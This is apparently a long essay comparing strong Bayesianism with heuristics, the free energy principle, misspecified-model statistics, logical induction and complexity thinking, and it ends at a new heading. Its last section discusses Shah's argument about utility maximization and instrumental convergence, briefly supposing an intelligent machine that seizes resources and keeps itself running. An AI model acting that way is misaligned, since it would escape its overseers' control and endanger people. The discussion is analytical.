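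Heuristics sometimes predict better than regression. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, reanalysed a set of house prices and found that the take-the-best heuristic predicted better than regression when both had learned from 20 comparisons, but worse after 100. Some psychologists had concluded from such cases that ignoring information can improve a decision even when thinking takes no effort. Parpart and colleagues disagreed, and began their argument by proving that the heuristics are limiting cases of Bayesian inference.

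For tallying, the proof uses the bell-curve prior that turns ordinary regression into regression with a penalty for large weights. The prior is centred on zero and has a width $\eta$. Parpart and colleagues cut off half of each curve, on the assumption that the direction of each cue is already known (extra floor area never lowers the price, for example). They then let $\eta$ shrink towards zero, which makes the prior infinitely strong. All the weights shrink too, but relative to $\eta$ they approach the same value:

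$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[w_i]}{\eta} \;\to\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.80$$

The model's choice between the houses depends only on the relative sizes of the weights. If the weights are equal, the model just counts cues, which is tallying. A very weak prior gives something close to ordinary regression. To get take-the-best, the paper uses a different prior, which suppresses information about how the cues overlap.

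With a prior of any finite strength, the model will learn from enough sales that floor area matters more than the garden. Tallying is the limit in which the prior becomes infinitely strong, and it loses this ability however much data it has, just as an ellipse loses a property when it becomes a parabola.

The proof doesn't show which method predicts best, so Parpart and colleagues ran simulations on 20 datasets that earlier researchers had used to compare heuristics with regression. They trained the first model on samples of different sizes, varied the strength of the prior, and tested the predictions on new comparisons. A prior of intermediate strength gave the best predictions in all 20 datasets at every sample size. The model that leads to take-the-best also did best at intermediate strengths in all 20.

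The best point on a scale can't be worse than the points at its ends, so part of this result was guaranteed. The simulations also showed that the best point was never at the end where the heuristics are, which wasn't guaranteed. If all the cues had mattered equally, tallying would have been very hard to beat. Before Paul has seen how well his prior predicts, he can't tell from the simulations how strong it should be.

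No dataset could refute the paper's more general claim, that using more information never hurts, though the simulations might make it seem testable. The claim is about a Bayesian whose model is correct, and the paper explicitly sets aside limits on computation. Paul may still do well to tally if he has ten seconds to decide.

The wider framework was useful here because it put the rival methods on one scale and drew attention to the models in between, which then made better predictions. Someone who had merely said that tallying was "really Bayesian" would have had no reason to consider those intermediate models.

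### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston founded a much wider framework, the free energy principle. According to the principle, anything that persists as a distinct thing will look as if it minimizes a quantity called variational free energy. Friston applies it to the brain and to living things in general, and Ramstead (2024), in *The Free Energy Principle*, extends it to rocks, trees and societies. Friston told ALIUS Bulletin (2018) that the principle can't be falsified and that "there's not much you can do with it" except ask whether measurable systems conform to it.

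The mathematics is easiest to follow for a system that only observes. Let $o$ be an observation, $s$ a possible hidden cause of it, and $q(s)$ the probability that the system assigns to that cause. The free energy is

$$F[q] = \sum_s q(s)\,\log\frac{q(s)}{p(o,s)} = D\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)\big] - \log p(o)$$

where $D$ measures how far $q$ is from the answer that Bayes' rule gives. $D$ is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. The last term doesn't depend on $q$, so the way to minimize free energy is to adopt the Bayesian answer.

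In the example of the drawer with one ordinary coin and one two-headed coin, Anna has drawn a coin and seen one head. If she gives the two-headed coin a probability of 1/2, her free energy is 0.35, using natural logarithms. At 0.9 it is 0.44. Her free energy is lowest, at 0.29, when she gives it a probability of 2/3, the same probability that Bayes' rule gave before.

Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, concludes that the free energy principle, in its general form, redescribes the older hypothesis that the brain is Bayesian and makes the same predictions. Any experiment that supports one therefore supports the other equally. Their predictions differ only when researchers add assumptions.

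The most influential addition leads to *predictive coding*, in which higher areas of the brain send predictions down and lower areas send back only the errors. To derive it, researchers assume that the brain's model of the world has layers, that its beliefs take the form of separate bell curves, that a simpler formula can stand in for free energy, and that the brain minimizes that formula in small downhill steps. Gershman finds ample evidence for the resulting predictions, but he stresses that they depend on all these assumptions together. If an experiment contradicted predictive coding, researchers would have to work out which assumption was wrong.

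An experimenter could also tell the frameworks apart by watching which actions an animal chooses. Suppose the animal would learn the same amount from two actions, but one has a more predictable result. An animal that cares only about information would have no preference, while one that minimizes expected free energy would choose the more predictable action.

The difference is harder to find once rewards are involved. Proponents often treat an outcome's value as the logarithm of its probability, so that an animal "expects" whatever it prefers. Gershman objects that likely outcomes can be bad, as when someone born into poverty goes without basic goods. If theorists may choose the probabilities to match the preferences, they are doing ordinary decision theory in different notation.

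Defenders of the free energy principle accept that it is unfalsifiable but deny that this is a problem. Friston compares it to a principle of physics, and Ramstead compares it to calculus. Both say people should test the particular models built with it. Friston adds that some of these models have done badly, including the idea that neurons represent probabilities by drawing random samples.

Isomura, Kotani and colleagues carried out such a test in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (2023). They grew neurons from rat embryos on a dish with 64 electrodes and stimulated them through 32 of these. Two hidden signals switched on and off at random. Half of the 32 electrodes followed the first signal 75% of the time and the second 25% of the time, and the other half did the reverse. Over 100 sessions, some neurons came to respond mainly to one hidden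 signal and some to the other.

The researchers fitted a model to the first ten sessions and used it to predict the other 90. In 30 experiments, the average error in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4%. This figure compares squared quantities, so the typical error in the strengths themselves could be as large as 20%. Even so, the prediction could have failed badly. The model also predicted that neurons would learn poorly if they started out too excitable or not excitable enough, and drugs that produced these conditions did impair learning.

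It is less clear how much the experiment supports the free energy principle. Isomura and colleagues made their predictions by minimizing a function derived from a standard model of a neural network, and they rely on a proof that this function is the same as free energy. A researcher who had never heard of the principle could have minimized the same function and predicted the same results. The experiment is good evidence for the network model. The principle was useful in leading people to that model, much as the principle of least action leads physicists to useful formulas.

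This makes some criticism of the principle look exaggerated. *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory*, a hostile preprint, claims that the principle has never produced a new, testable prediction about the brain or behaviour. The rat neurons are a counterexample if models built with the principle count. *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* is more careful. It objects to the principle as a grand theory of the whole brain, down to the circuit that regulates the heartbeat, but not to the hypothesis that one system in the mammalian brain processes the senses by approximate Bayesian inference, which might be true or false.

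Even the free energy principle may be open to one kind of test, which is whether real systems meet its assumptions. *Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle* points out that the mathematics assumes a system in a steady state, a certain kind of random noise, and a boundary that separates inside from outside in a precise statistical sense. No animal is exactly in a steady state, because animals age and die. When the essay appeared in 2020, nobody knew whether small violations of the assumptions would matter as little as they do in astronomy, where treating planets as single points causes almost no error.

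## Bayesianism and complexity thinking

Unlike Friston's principle, which is about whatever persists, strong Bayesianism is about whatever reasons well. In *Beautiful Probability*, Yudkowsky writes of any approximation to the ideal calculation that "both its failures and successes will be explainable in terms of Bayesian probability theory". This is weaker than his claim that an approximation works to the extent that it comes close to the ideal. Atomic physics can explain why a bridge stands up, for example, without implying that good bridges approximate an ideal atom.

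Ngo ran into this difference in his 2020 essay *Against strong bayesianism*. He had quoted the claim about approximation, but a reader pointed out that he hadn't rebutted it, so he replaced it with the sentence about explanation.

### Laws and tools

Yudkowsky defended his view at greater length in 2018, in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*. He contrasted toolbox thinkers, who pick methods to suit the job and distrust talk of a single optimal way, with law thinkers, who want to know what is optimal even if nobody can achieve it.

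His main example is a maze. Every maze with a way through has a shortest path, whether or not anyone knows it. A walker with a poor memory may do best by keeping her left hand on the wall, which works if connected walls join the start to the exit. Suppose the owner truthfully tells her that the next right turn is on the shortest path. She may still be wise to ignore him, because breaking her rule once could leave her circling an island of walls. But if she knows that a shorter path exists, she may think of writing a phone app that maps the maze. Similarly, thinking about a Carnot engine can help an engineer notice heat leaks.

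Yudkowsky grants that the shortest path may not be the best one. Someone in a wheelchair will want to avoid the stairs, for example. His essay is a good answer to people who reject an ideal merely because nobody can compute it.

The comparison is also weaker because the length of a path is a fact about the maze, while the Bayesian answer depends on the reasoner's prior and on which hypotheses she considers. Using Bayes' rule is like finding the shortest path on the walker's own map, so if the map leaves out a wall, the left-hand rule may get her out sooner.

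This matters for the essay's most testable claim, that "you can't get a higher expected score by making any different update". An expected score is an average weighted by probabilities, so we need to know whose probabilities they are.

### What the supporting theorems prove

Yudkowsky appeals to a family of theorems, the best known of which concern the *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose Anna will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains tomorrow, and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells her both for £1.20, and she collects £1 whether or not it rains. Her prices imply probabilities that add up to 1.2, but the rules of probability require them to add up to 1. Someone is open to a set of bets like this if, and only if, they break those rules.

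The argument also applies to updating. In the drawer example, Anna gave the two-headed coin a probability of 1/2 before the toss and 2/3 after seeing a head. Suppose she announces that she will go to 4/5 instead. Before the toss, a bookmaker pays her 67p for a ticket worth £1 if the coin is two-headed, with the sale cancelled if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, he sells the ticket back to her for 80p. By adding a small side bet on the toss, he can make her lose 10p either way.

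These results assume that Anna's degrees of belief are prices at which she will buy or sell any combination of bets. The results about updating also assume that she has chosen a rule in advance and that the bookmaker knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the Dutch book as a pragmatic test of self-defeat. The test only detects conflicts among beliefs, so Anna could pass it while being 99% sure of rain in the Sahara tomorrow.

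The physicist Richard Cox argued for treating degrees of belief as probabilities without appealing to betting. He assumed that a number measures how strongly someone believes one thing given another. He also assumed that belief in "not A" depends only on belief in A, and that belief in "A and B" depends only on belief in A and belief in B given A. Cox's theorem, as people usually state it, says that these numbers must be probabilities, perhaps expressed on a different scale.

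These assumptions do not guarantee that beliefs can be rescaled into probabilities. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern describes a counterexample with finitely many possibilities, in which both kinds of dependence are smooth and well behaved but no such rescaling exists. The proof works if the degrees of belief come arbitrarily close to every value between 0 and 1, which requires infinitely many possibilities. Someone with a finite problem could get these by imagining an endless series of irrelevant coin tosses, but Halpern objects that they would then need beliefs about events they never wanted to consider.

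*From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) avoids this difficulty. It requires a system of plausible reasoning to preserve certain features of ordinary propositional logic, and it derives probabilities without assuming that degrees of belief are numbers or even that any two are comparable. *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, by the same author, presents this result as strengthening the case for strong Bayesianism. The result answers much of Halpern's complaint, but it starts from premises that someone has already written in propositional logic and can't show whether those premises are the right ones.

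The third kind of result, the *complete class theorem*, comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. A rule for making decisions from data is *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Under certain technical conditions, every admissible rule is the Bayesian rule for some prior, or a limit of such rules. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, a 2025 essay, calls this by far the best argument Bayesians have, but points out that the prior need not express what anyone believes. Admissible rules can also be terrible. For example, a rule that ignores the data and always estimates a coin's bias at 0.9 is admissible, because no other rule does as well when the bias is 0.9.

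The words "or a limit" apply to Yudkowsky's regression example, because ordinary regression is a limiting case of Bayesian methods and only the version with a penalty is a restriction. Ordinary regression corresponds to a prior that favours no line over another, which is impossible because it would have to spread a total probability of 1 evenly over an infinite range.

Davis objects in *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory* that all these theorems prove only that some probabilistic model exists for a rational reasoner, not that a useful one does.

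### A fair coin that the model leaves out

Greaves and Wallace (2006) proved the theorem closest to Yudkowsky's claim about scores. In *Justifying conditionalisation*, they showed that, under certain conditions, Bayes' rule is the only way of updating that maximizes expected epistemic utility, a score for how good someone's beliefs are given how the world is.

The reasoning is simple for one common score. Suppose Anna announces a probability for each outcome of a toss and then pays a penalty of $-\ln$ of the probability she gave to what happened. The unit of this penalty is the *nat*. If she believes the probabilities $p$ but announces $q$, the penalty she expects is

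$$\mathbb{E}_p[-\ln q] = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q)$$

where $H(p)$ is the penalty she would expect if she announced $p$ itself. $D$ is the same measure of distance as in the free energy formula, so it is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. She therefore expects to do best by announcing what she believes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* states that the expectation is "by the lights of the agent's original credence function", meaning the probabilities she held before the evidence came in. If the tosses follow some other distribution $g$, her average penalty is $H(g) + D(g\,\|\,q)$. The best announcement is then $g$, whatever her own beliefs $p$ are.

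We can see the consequences with a coin. Paul is a Bayesian who considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 30% of the time and that it does so 70% of the time. He starts with a probability of 1/2 for each. The coin is in fact fair. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, his odds are

$$\frac{P(0.7 \mid \text{data})}{P(0.3 \mid \text{data})} = \left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{h-t}$$

After 54 heads in 100 tosses, an ordinary result for a fair coin, Paul gives odds of about 880 to 1 that the coin favours heads. After 46 heads, he would be equally sure that it favours tails. As the tosses continue, the gap between heads and tails tends to widen, so he spends nearly all his time almost certain of something false, though now and then he switches from one false belief to the other. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010) describes the general case, in which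 a Bayesian can alternate for ever between several hypotheses that are equally close to the truth.

Anna doesn't learn anything. She announces a probability of one half for every toss. Their long-run penalties, in nats per toss, are:

| | What Paul expects | What happens with the fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Paul, updating by Bayes' rule | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Anna, always announcing one half | 0.69 | 0.69 |

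Paul's actual penalty is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(0.7 \times 0.3)$, or 0.78. Yudkowsky's sentence is true if expected scores are calculated from Paul's own beliefs, because no other update then has a better one, but it is false if they are calculated from how the coin actually behaves. Paul's two hypotheses balanced, so his forecast for the first toss was also one half, and he would have matched Anna's score if he had never updated.

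*Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) works through a similar case, in which the coin is fair but the Bayesian considers only two probabilities of heads, 0.3 and 0.6. The first few tosses improve the Bayesian's average forecast, bringing it close to one half. Further tosses make it worse, because it settles on 0.6, the nearer of the two wrong answers.

Paul couldn't have predicted this using his model. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) cites a result by the mathematician Joseph Doob, which implies that a Bayesian like Paul starts out certain that he will converge on the truth.

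Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, shows that the theorem also requires that the things a reasoner might learn exclude each other and cover every possibility, and that she is certain that whatever she learns is true. In the Monty Hall puzzle, the things she might learn don't exclude each other. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a car. The host, who always opens another door with a goat behind it, opens door 3. If she updates on "there is a goat behind door 3", her probability that the car is behind door 1 rises to 1/2. If she updates on "I learned that there is a goat behind door 3", it stays at 1/3, which is correct. Schoenfield proves that the second kind of update is best in general. Most Bayesians could accept this as a friendly correction, but it doesn't help Paul.

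### "Include one half"

The obvious fix is for Paul to add the fair coin to his list. Yudkowsky anticipates this in *Beautiful Probability*, where he writes that another method can beat the exact Bayesian calculation only by using knowledge the Bayesian has left out, and that the Bayesian will do at least as well once he includes it.

This advice works very well. If Paul gives the fair coin a prior probability of 1/3, his total penalty will never exceed Anna's by more than $\ln 3$, or 1.1 nats. More generally, a Bayesian's total penalty exceeds that of any hypothesis on his list by at most $-\ln$ of the prior probability he gave it. This holds for every possible sequence of tosses, so it requires no assumption about how the coin works. It held even for Paul's original list, where he did almost as well as the better of two bad hypotheses.

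But the advice defends the framework by changing the model. Suppose that Paul now allows every possible bias, and that a machine makes the coin alternate endlessly between heads and tails. He will settle on one half and have a log loss of 0.69 nats per toss, while a child who spots the pattern will have none. Paul can then add alternating coins to his list of hypotheses. Each such addition is sensible, and each failure counts against the particular list he was using. The claim that some Bayesian would have done just as well survives every failure, much as the claim that some set of circles fits each planet's path survived every failed fit.

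Paul might also notice that something is wrong before anyone tells him which hypothesis to add. He gives odds of 880 to 1 to the hypothesis that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, but if that were true, he would see 54 heads or fewer in only about one in 1,900 runs of 100 tosses. Gelman and Shalizi recommend checks like this, which they call non-Bayesian because they test a model without comparing it to another. A strong Bayesian may reply that Paul had always kept a small probability for "something else". But "something else" doesn't assign a probability to 54 heads, so he can't put it into Bayes' rule.

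Real analyses usually resemble Paul's. According to *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026), the assumptions behind a Bayesian analysis almost never hold in practice. Collecting more data weakens the influence of a bad prior, but it generally doesn't fix a bad model.

### Turning down the learning rate

One remedy is to learn more slowly. Let $\theta$ be a hypothesis and $y$ the data. Statisticians raise the probability of the data to a power $\eta$, called the learning rate, before multiplying by the prior:

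$$P_\eta(\theta \mid y) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,P(y \mid \theta)^{\eta}$$

Bayes' rule is the case where the rate $\eta$ is 1, and a reasoner with a rate of 0 never changes her mind. Paul needed a rate of 0 because any fixed positive rate would only have delayed his trouble.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, tested the idea on a more natural problem. For each data point they simulated a coin toss. If it came up heads, they picked a random $x$ between −1 and 1 and set $y$ to zero plus random noise. If it came up tails, they put the point at exactly (0, 0). The best curve through such data is the flat line $y = 0$. Their Bayesian model included this line along with polynomials up to degree 50, and it assumed the same noise level for every point.

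The points without noise caused the damage, even though they look easy. With 100 points, the standard Bayesian method fitted a wiggly curve that predicted badly. An algorithm that adjusts the learning rate to the data chose a rate of about 0.4 and did very well. In further experiments, the standard method moved to more complex models as the data increased. When the researchers changed the data to fit the assumption about noise, the standard method again did excellently.

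How bad the failure looks depends on how the predictions are scored. Grünwald and van Ommen measured squared error, and they note that standard Bayesian updating is fine if one cares about the logarithmic penalty. They also leave open how often real data cause the failure.

A strong Bayesian can say that the slower learner succeeded because it came closer to the conclusions of a Bayesian with the right model of noise. This may well be true, but Grünwald and van Ommen found the better learning rate without that model, by checking predictions, and their attempt to choose the rate by Bayesian methods failed. A strong Bayesian would have needed to know what was wrong with the assumptions about noise to predict this success rather than explain it afterward.

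The formula also reverses the subsumption argument, because it makes Bayesian updating a special case of a wider method. Jewson reviews a still wider framework, in which the reasoner can replace the logarithmic penalty with almost any measure of how badly a hypothesis fits. Being a special case doesn't make Bayesian updating redundant, because someone still has to choose the learning rate and the measure of fit, and a Bayesian with a good model can keep the standard choices for both.

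### Ngo's objection to the ideal

Suppose Paul keeps adding hypotheses until nothing is missing. He ends up with *Solomonoff induction*, an ideal from the 1960s in which the hypotheses are all the programs a computer could run and shorter programs get more prior probability. These hypotheses cover fair coins, alternating coins and every other pattern a computer could produce. Nobody can carry out the whole calculation, even in principle.

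In *Against strong bayesianism*, Ngo criticizes this kind of ideal. He compares it with Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary AI that consists of a gigantic lookup table. In Ngo's version, the table holds the best action for every series of inputs that takes less than a million years to observe. Blockhead would behave perfectly for a million years, but nobody would study it to learn how thinking works, since it only looks things up. An ideal Bayesian simulates every possible universe, which Ngo argues is also a different operation from thinking, one that "just happens to look the same in the infinite limit".

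The essay includes a dialogue in which literal-minded Alice tries to become more like an ideal Bayesian. She proposes to ignore old evidence, because an ideal Bayesian has already drawn every consequence from it, and to stop testing her ideas by making predictions in advance, because an ideal Bayesian gains nothing by doing so. Bob, a Bayesian, has to talk her out of both proposals.

Alice's mistakes are like the single right turn that ruins the left-hand rule in Yudkowsky's maze. Copying one feature of the ideal can make a limited reasoner worse. Anyone defending the approximation claim therefore needs a measure of distance from the ideal that counts Alice's changes as moving away from it.

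One commenter replied sarcastically that if things that agree only in a limit teach us nothing about each other, we should also give up linear approximations, thermodynamics, and computer arithmetic that approximates real numbers. Another replied that people should check, in each new field, whether the limit is informative. For example, the matrix multiplication algorithms that are fastest in the limit are impractical. Ngo admitted that he had no general rule for telling useful idealizations from useless ones, so his comparison with Blockhead is better as a warning than as a refutation.

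A programmer described how the Bayesian view helped him find what was wrong with a spelling and grammar checker he had inherited. Its formula was scattered over many files, and he worked out that it was multiplying a prior by evidence. The formula raised two of the probabilities to different powers, for no reason he could think of. This led him to discover that the team had been tuning the program on its own test data. Fixing that and making the two powers equal improved the checker. In the final version, however, the shared power was not 1, so the program was using a learning rate that strict Bayesian updating doesn't allow.

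### Models and degrees of truth

In his 2024 essay, Ngo shifted his focus from the ideal reasoner to what a reasoner has beliefs about. A Bayesian assigns probabilities to statements that are either true or false, while much of our knowledge consists of models that are only roughly right. The Earth is not exactly a sphere, but a sphere is a good model of it for astronomy, a useless one for finding somewhere to ski, and a far better one overall than a flat disc. A Bayesian who gives both shapes a probability of almost zero has not recorded that the sphere is closer to the truth.

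Ngo also complained that the Bayesian account of evidence doesn't fit scientific discovery, where most of the work is constructing a theory to test. A *bit* of evidence rules out half the possibilities, which is a helpful way to think about guessing a stranger's name. But if every doctorate in fundamental physics had contributed one usable bit about how to reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics, physicists would have solved the problem long ago.

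Wentworth disputed the need for degrees of truth. He argued that if Ngo says a shop is 500 metres away, the useful question is how many metres off Ngo might be. Wentworth added that someone who knows every physical fact may still be uncertain what a vague word means. He compared this to a standard model of a gas, in which a Bayesian who knows the speed of every particle is still slightly uncertain about the temperature.

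Ngo answered this about a year later. Suppose Wentworth handles the vagueness of "sphere" by giving "the Earth is a sphere" a probability of 0.8. Every point on a sphere's surface is equally far from its centre, so he should also give a probability of at least 0.8 to the claim that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre. That claim is plainly false, since the Earth has mountains.

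Wentworth can reasonably reply that "sphere" probably means "roughly round". On that meaning, the points needn't be equally far from the centre, so the inference fails. But he then has to supply a list of possible meanings, which Bayes' rule doesn't provide.

Nobody can yet derive Bayesianism from the wider theory Ngo has in mind because, as he says himself, he hasn't defined degrees of truth. The coin example also suggests that he defined the special case too narrowly. He confined Bayesian reasoning to cases where exactly one hypothesis is exactly true, but for Bayesian forecasting a hypothesis need only be good enough for the purpose. Suppose a coin lands heads 52% of the time, and the closest hypothesis on Paul's list is that the coin is fair. All his hypotheses are false, but the expected log loss of the fair-coin hypothesis is only 0.0008 nats per toss higher than that of the true one,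 so he will hardly notice the difference.

### Logical induction

Researchers have developed a wider framework that drops a different Bayesian assumption. The rules of probability require the same probability for statements that are logically equivalent, and a probability of 1 for anything that follows from what the reasoner is certain of. Consider the claim that the ten-billionth digit of π is 7. Its truth or falsity follows from mathematics, so a perfect Bayesian would already give it a probability of 0 or 1. Paul hasn't done the calculation, so 1/10 seems a sensible probability for him to give it.

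*Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues introduced in 2016, describes how someone could hold such beliefs well. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market where a share in a mathematical claim pays £1 if the claim turns out to be true. A logical inductor sets prices so that no trader who can compute his trades reasonably fast will make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

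Suppose the market keeps pricing claims of the form "this digit of π is 7" at 30p, while about a tenth of the digits turn out to be 7. A trader can sell shares in these claims at an average profit of 20p each for as long as the market lasts. The rule forbids this endless profit, so the prices must eventually fall towards 10p unless the reasoner can work out the digits in time.

The rule is a weaker form of the Dutch book condition. The original requires that no bookmaker, however clever, can secure even a small profit. Logical induction permits some losses and protects the reasoner only against opponents with limited computing power. Its prices may break the rules of probability at any given moment, but they come to obey them as thinking time goes to infinity, so coherent Bayesian beliefs are a limiting case.

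It also relaxes Bayes' rule. If Paul spends an hour calculating and changes his mind about a digit, he has made no new observation to update on. *Radical Probabilism* explains this wider range of reasoning using a closely related philosophy, in which beliefs may change without the usual kind of update.

People disagree about whether logical induction is still Bayesianism. Ngo lists it among the alternatives but says the label isn't crucial, while Wentworth regards it as basically Bayesian. The mathematics is the same under either label. Logical induction allows states of mind that the older theory forbids, but it still rules out many others, such as forever assigning too high a probability to sevens. It is no more practical than the older theory, because the known algorithm is far too slow for real problems.

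### Where are the wins?

A reasoner who updates perfectly still has to decide which hypotheses to consider, and complexity thinking is largely advice about this. In *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)*, a written dialogue from December 2023, Nora Ammann and Oliver Habryka argue over whether the advice is any good. Ammann, a co-founder of PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, defends the field. Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, is sceptical.

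Habryka calls complex-systems thinking "usually a trap". He had worked hard several times to understand such papers and decided that they had no real content. He also asks how the field makes progress, since experimenters and mathematicians have agreed ways of settling questions. Ammann concedes that some of the work lacks substance, but replies that the better work shares methods from physics and from the study of networks and changing systems.

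Her clearest example is complexity economics. With better mathematics, she says, economists can relax the classical assumptions that people are rational and all alike and that markets are in equilibrium. Like Arthur, she is making a subsumption claim. It is of the restriction kind, because restoring the old assumptions gives back the classical model.

A problem Arthur published in 1994 shows how relaxing the assumptions can help. Each week, 100 people separately decide whether to visit a bar, which is pleasant only if fewer than 60 come. If they all trust the same forecast, it will be wrong, because everyone goes if it is below 60 and nobody goes otherwise. Arthur gave each simulated person several rules for predicting attendance, such as "the same as last week", and had them follow whichever had recently been most accurate. Attendance kept changing but averaged about 60.

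Classical game theory can also produce that average. If each person independently goes with a probability of about 60%, nobody has a reason to change. The two accounts differ on how much attendance varies. Independent choices would give a standard deviation of about 5 people, while in a simulation like Arthur's it depends on the mixture of rules. Someone could compare the two accounts by counting customers at a real bar.

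Habryka asks of complexity economics, "does it actually work?" He reads a lot about economics and rarely comes across it. He had earlier asked of the whole field, "Where are the wins?" Ammann mentions models of financial crises that drop the assumption of equilibrium, but says she would need to read up on what they have shown. She admits that there are fewer visible successes than she would have expected, and suspects that some have gone unnoticed because other economists absorbed the ideas.

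The most specific candidate is the economic complexity index. César Hidalgo and Ricardo Hausmann developed it from trade data, and a country scores highly if it exports many products that few other countries can make. Habryka read on Wikipedia that the index predicts growth in income per person 5 to 20 times better than measures of governance, competitiveness or schooling. He first guessed that this was "fake somehow", and that past growth alone would predict better. He then searched for a debunking, found none, and came across a favourable article from Our World in Data. This persuaded him that the idea had some merit.

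It was fair of him to change his mind, but the evidence is weak, because governance and schooling may be poor predictors of growth. A better test would compare forecasts published in advance with forecasts based only on a country's income and past growth, but the dialogue doesn't include one. Even a good result would do little to support Ammann's argument about relaxed assumptions, because the index is calculated from a table of countries and products, with no simulated people and no departure from equilibrium. Its success would instead support the field's network methods.

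The general question, as Ammann puts it, is how much predictive power a more complicated model gains from its extra complexity. The same question applies to the wider coin model, which had to spread its probability over more outcomes. Simulations with many varied agents have many adjustable details, so they can easily fit the past.

Some definitions of a complex system are so broad that they seem to cover everything. David Krakauer, who heads the Santa Fe Institute, the field's best-known research centre, has offered a narrower definition that counts only systems with some internal representation of the world they live in. This includes brains and microbes but excludes hurricanes, however intricate they are. The definition also gives some reason to study brains, economies and AI systems together.

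Wins are harder to find in work on AI itself. In *Complex Systems View of Large-Scale AI systems*, the speaker observes that networks in the brain are always active, while transformers, the networks behind language models, are not. The speaker suggests, as just an opinion, that this makes transformers much less capable of doing things on their own. But developers can run a transformer in a loop that feeds its output back to it, and AI agents now work through long tasks this way. The suggestion therefore looks doubtful unless such a loop counts as constant activity, and its supporters would have to decide whether it does before looking at the results.

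Arthur's bar problem suggests a prediction that would be easier to check. If thousands of drivers ask copies of one AI model for the quickest way home, they may all crowd onto the same side road, so traffic should vary more from day to day than if they consulted a variety of models. The prediction could fail if, for example, the model recommends routes at random.

### Whether the two views compete

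Subsumption arguments often don't settle disagreements between Bayesians and complexity researchers. Bayes' rule is a method for revising confidence in the models one has, while complexity researchers suggest what sort of models to build. A complexity researcher can fit a simulation by Bayesian methods, and a Bayesian can give some prior probability to a model with many varied agents.

Arthur's bar problem shows how Bayesianism and complexity thinking fit together. If 100 identical Bayesians have the same prior and the same attendance records, they will all make the same forecast, so unless they choose at random, they will all go or all stay at home. Bayes' rule can describe how each person learns, but the swings in attendance depend on how people's hypotheses differ, which the rule doesn't specify. A strong Bayesian could add that Arthur's simulated people approximate Bayesian updating when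 they switch to the most accurate rule of thumb. The complexity researcher can agree without changing her explanation of the swings.

Complexity thinking does suggest that Paul's predicament will be common. The people at the bar are trying to predict others who are trying to predict them, and the pattern shifts as they learn, so a fixed list of hypotheses about attendance will probably soon be wrong. Strong Bayesians can accept this too, but it makes choosing and repairing models a larger part of good reasoning, and the theorems about updating cover little of that part.

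The views do conflict over why complexity research works when it works. The strong Bayesian says it works because it comes close to an ideal Bayesian calculation. Neither side has tested this claim. To do so, the strong Bayesian would have to name the prior and the hypotheses in advance, then show that complexity researchers whose methods came closer to that calculation made better predictions.

The two approaches could also be compared on forecasting. A reader of Ammann and Habryka's dialogue proposed taking one problem, building each kind of model for it in the same computing environment, and comparing the answers by an agreed standard. Habryka would probably add large neural networks to the comparison, since he suspects they could already predict many complex systems well without anyone choosing the hypotheses by hand.

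## Whether every agent maximizes utility

Strong Bayesianism is about beliefs, and the corresponding claim about decisions is that any sufficiently capable agent is an expected utility maximizer. Some people who worry about advanced AI start from this claim, because a machine that competently maximizes the wrong thing could do enormous harm. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that they had inferred too much from it, since in one sense everything maximizes expected utility, including a robot that lies on the floor and twitches.

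### A robot that only twitches

Shah's argument starts from the robot's policy. Let $h$ be a history, meaning everything the robot has observed and done so far, and let $a$ be an action it could take next. Shah then defines a utility function:

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the robot twitches left or right once a second, following a list in its memory that begins left, left, right. At the start the history is empty and the first entry is "left", so twitching left has a utility of 1 and twitching right has a utility of 0. The same is true in the next second, and in the third the two values swap. After ten seconds the robot has a total of 10. Any other sequence would have given a lower total, so the robot has maximized this function. The same construction works for a chess program or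 a thermostat.

The utility function needs a small fix if the robot's actions affect how long it runs. Suppose the third twitch on the list tips the robot off a table and breaks it. Following the list then gives a total of 3, while twitching the other way would lose one point but allow seven more. We can fix this by setting the utility to 0 from the first departure from the list onwards, so that twitching the other way gives a total of only 2. If a robot chooses at random, we can give a utility of 1 to every action it might take, but then we can't use the function to predict how often it will take each one.

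Shah's construction proves that every policy maximizes some utility function over histories. The function redescribes the policy, because we have to know what the robot will do in the eleventh second before we can write down the function for that second. The construction doesn't show that the robot calculates anything or would mind being switched off.

This matters because of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals would all find it useful to gather resources and keep themselves running. A commenter suggested to Shah that even a twitching robot might seize resources to keep twitching. Shah agreed that a highly intelligent machine trying to twitch as much as possible would be a threat. But a motor connected to a random number generator isn't trying to do that, and it won't respond if it breaks down.

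### Apples, bananas and dates

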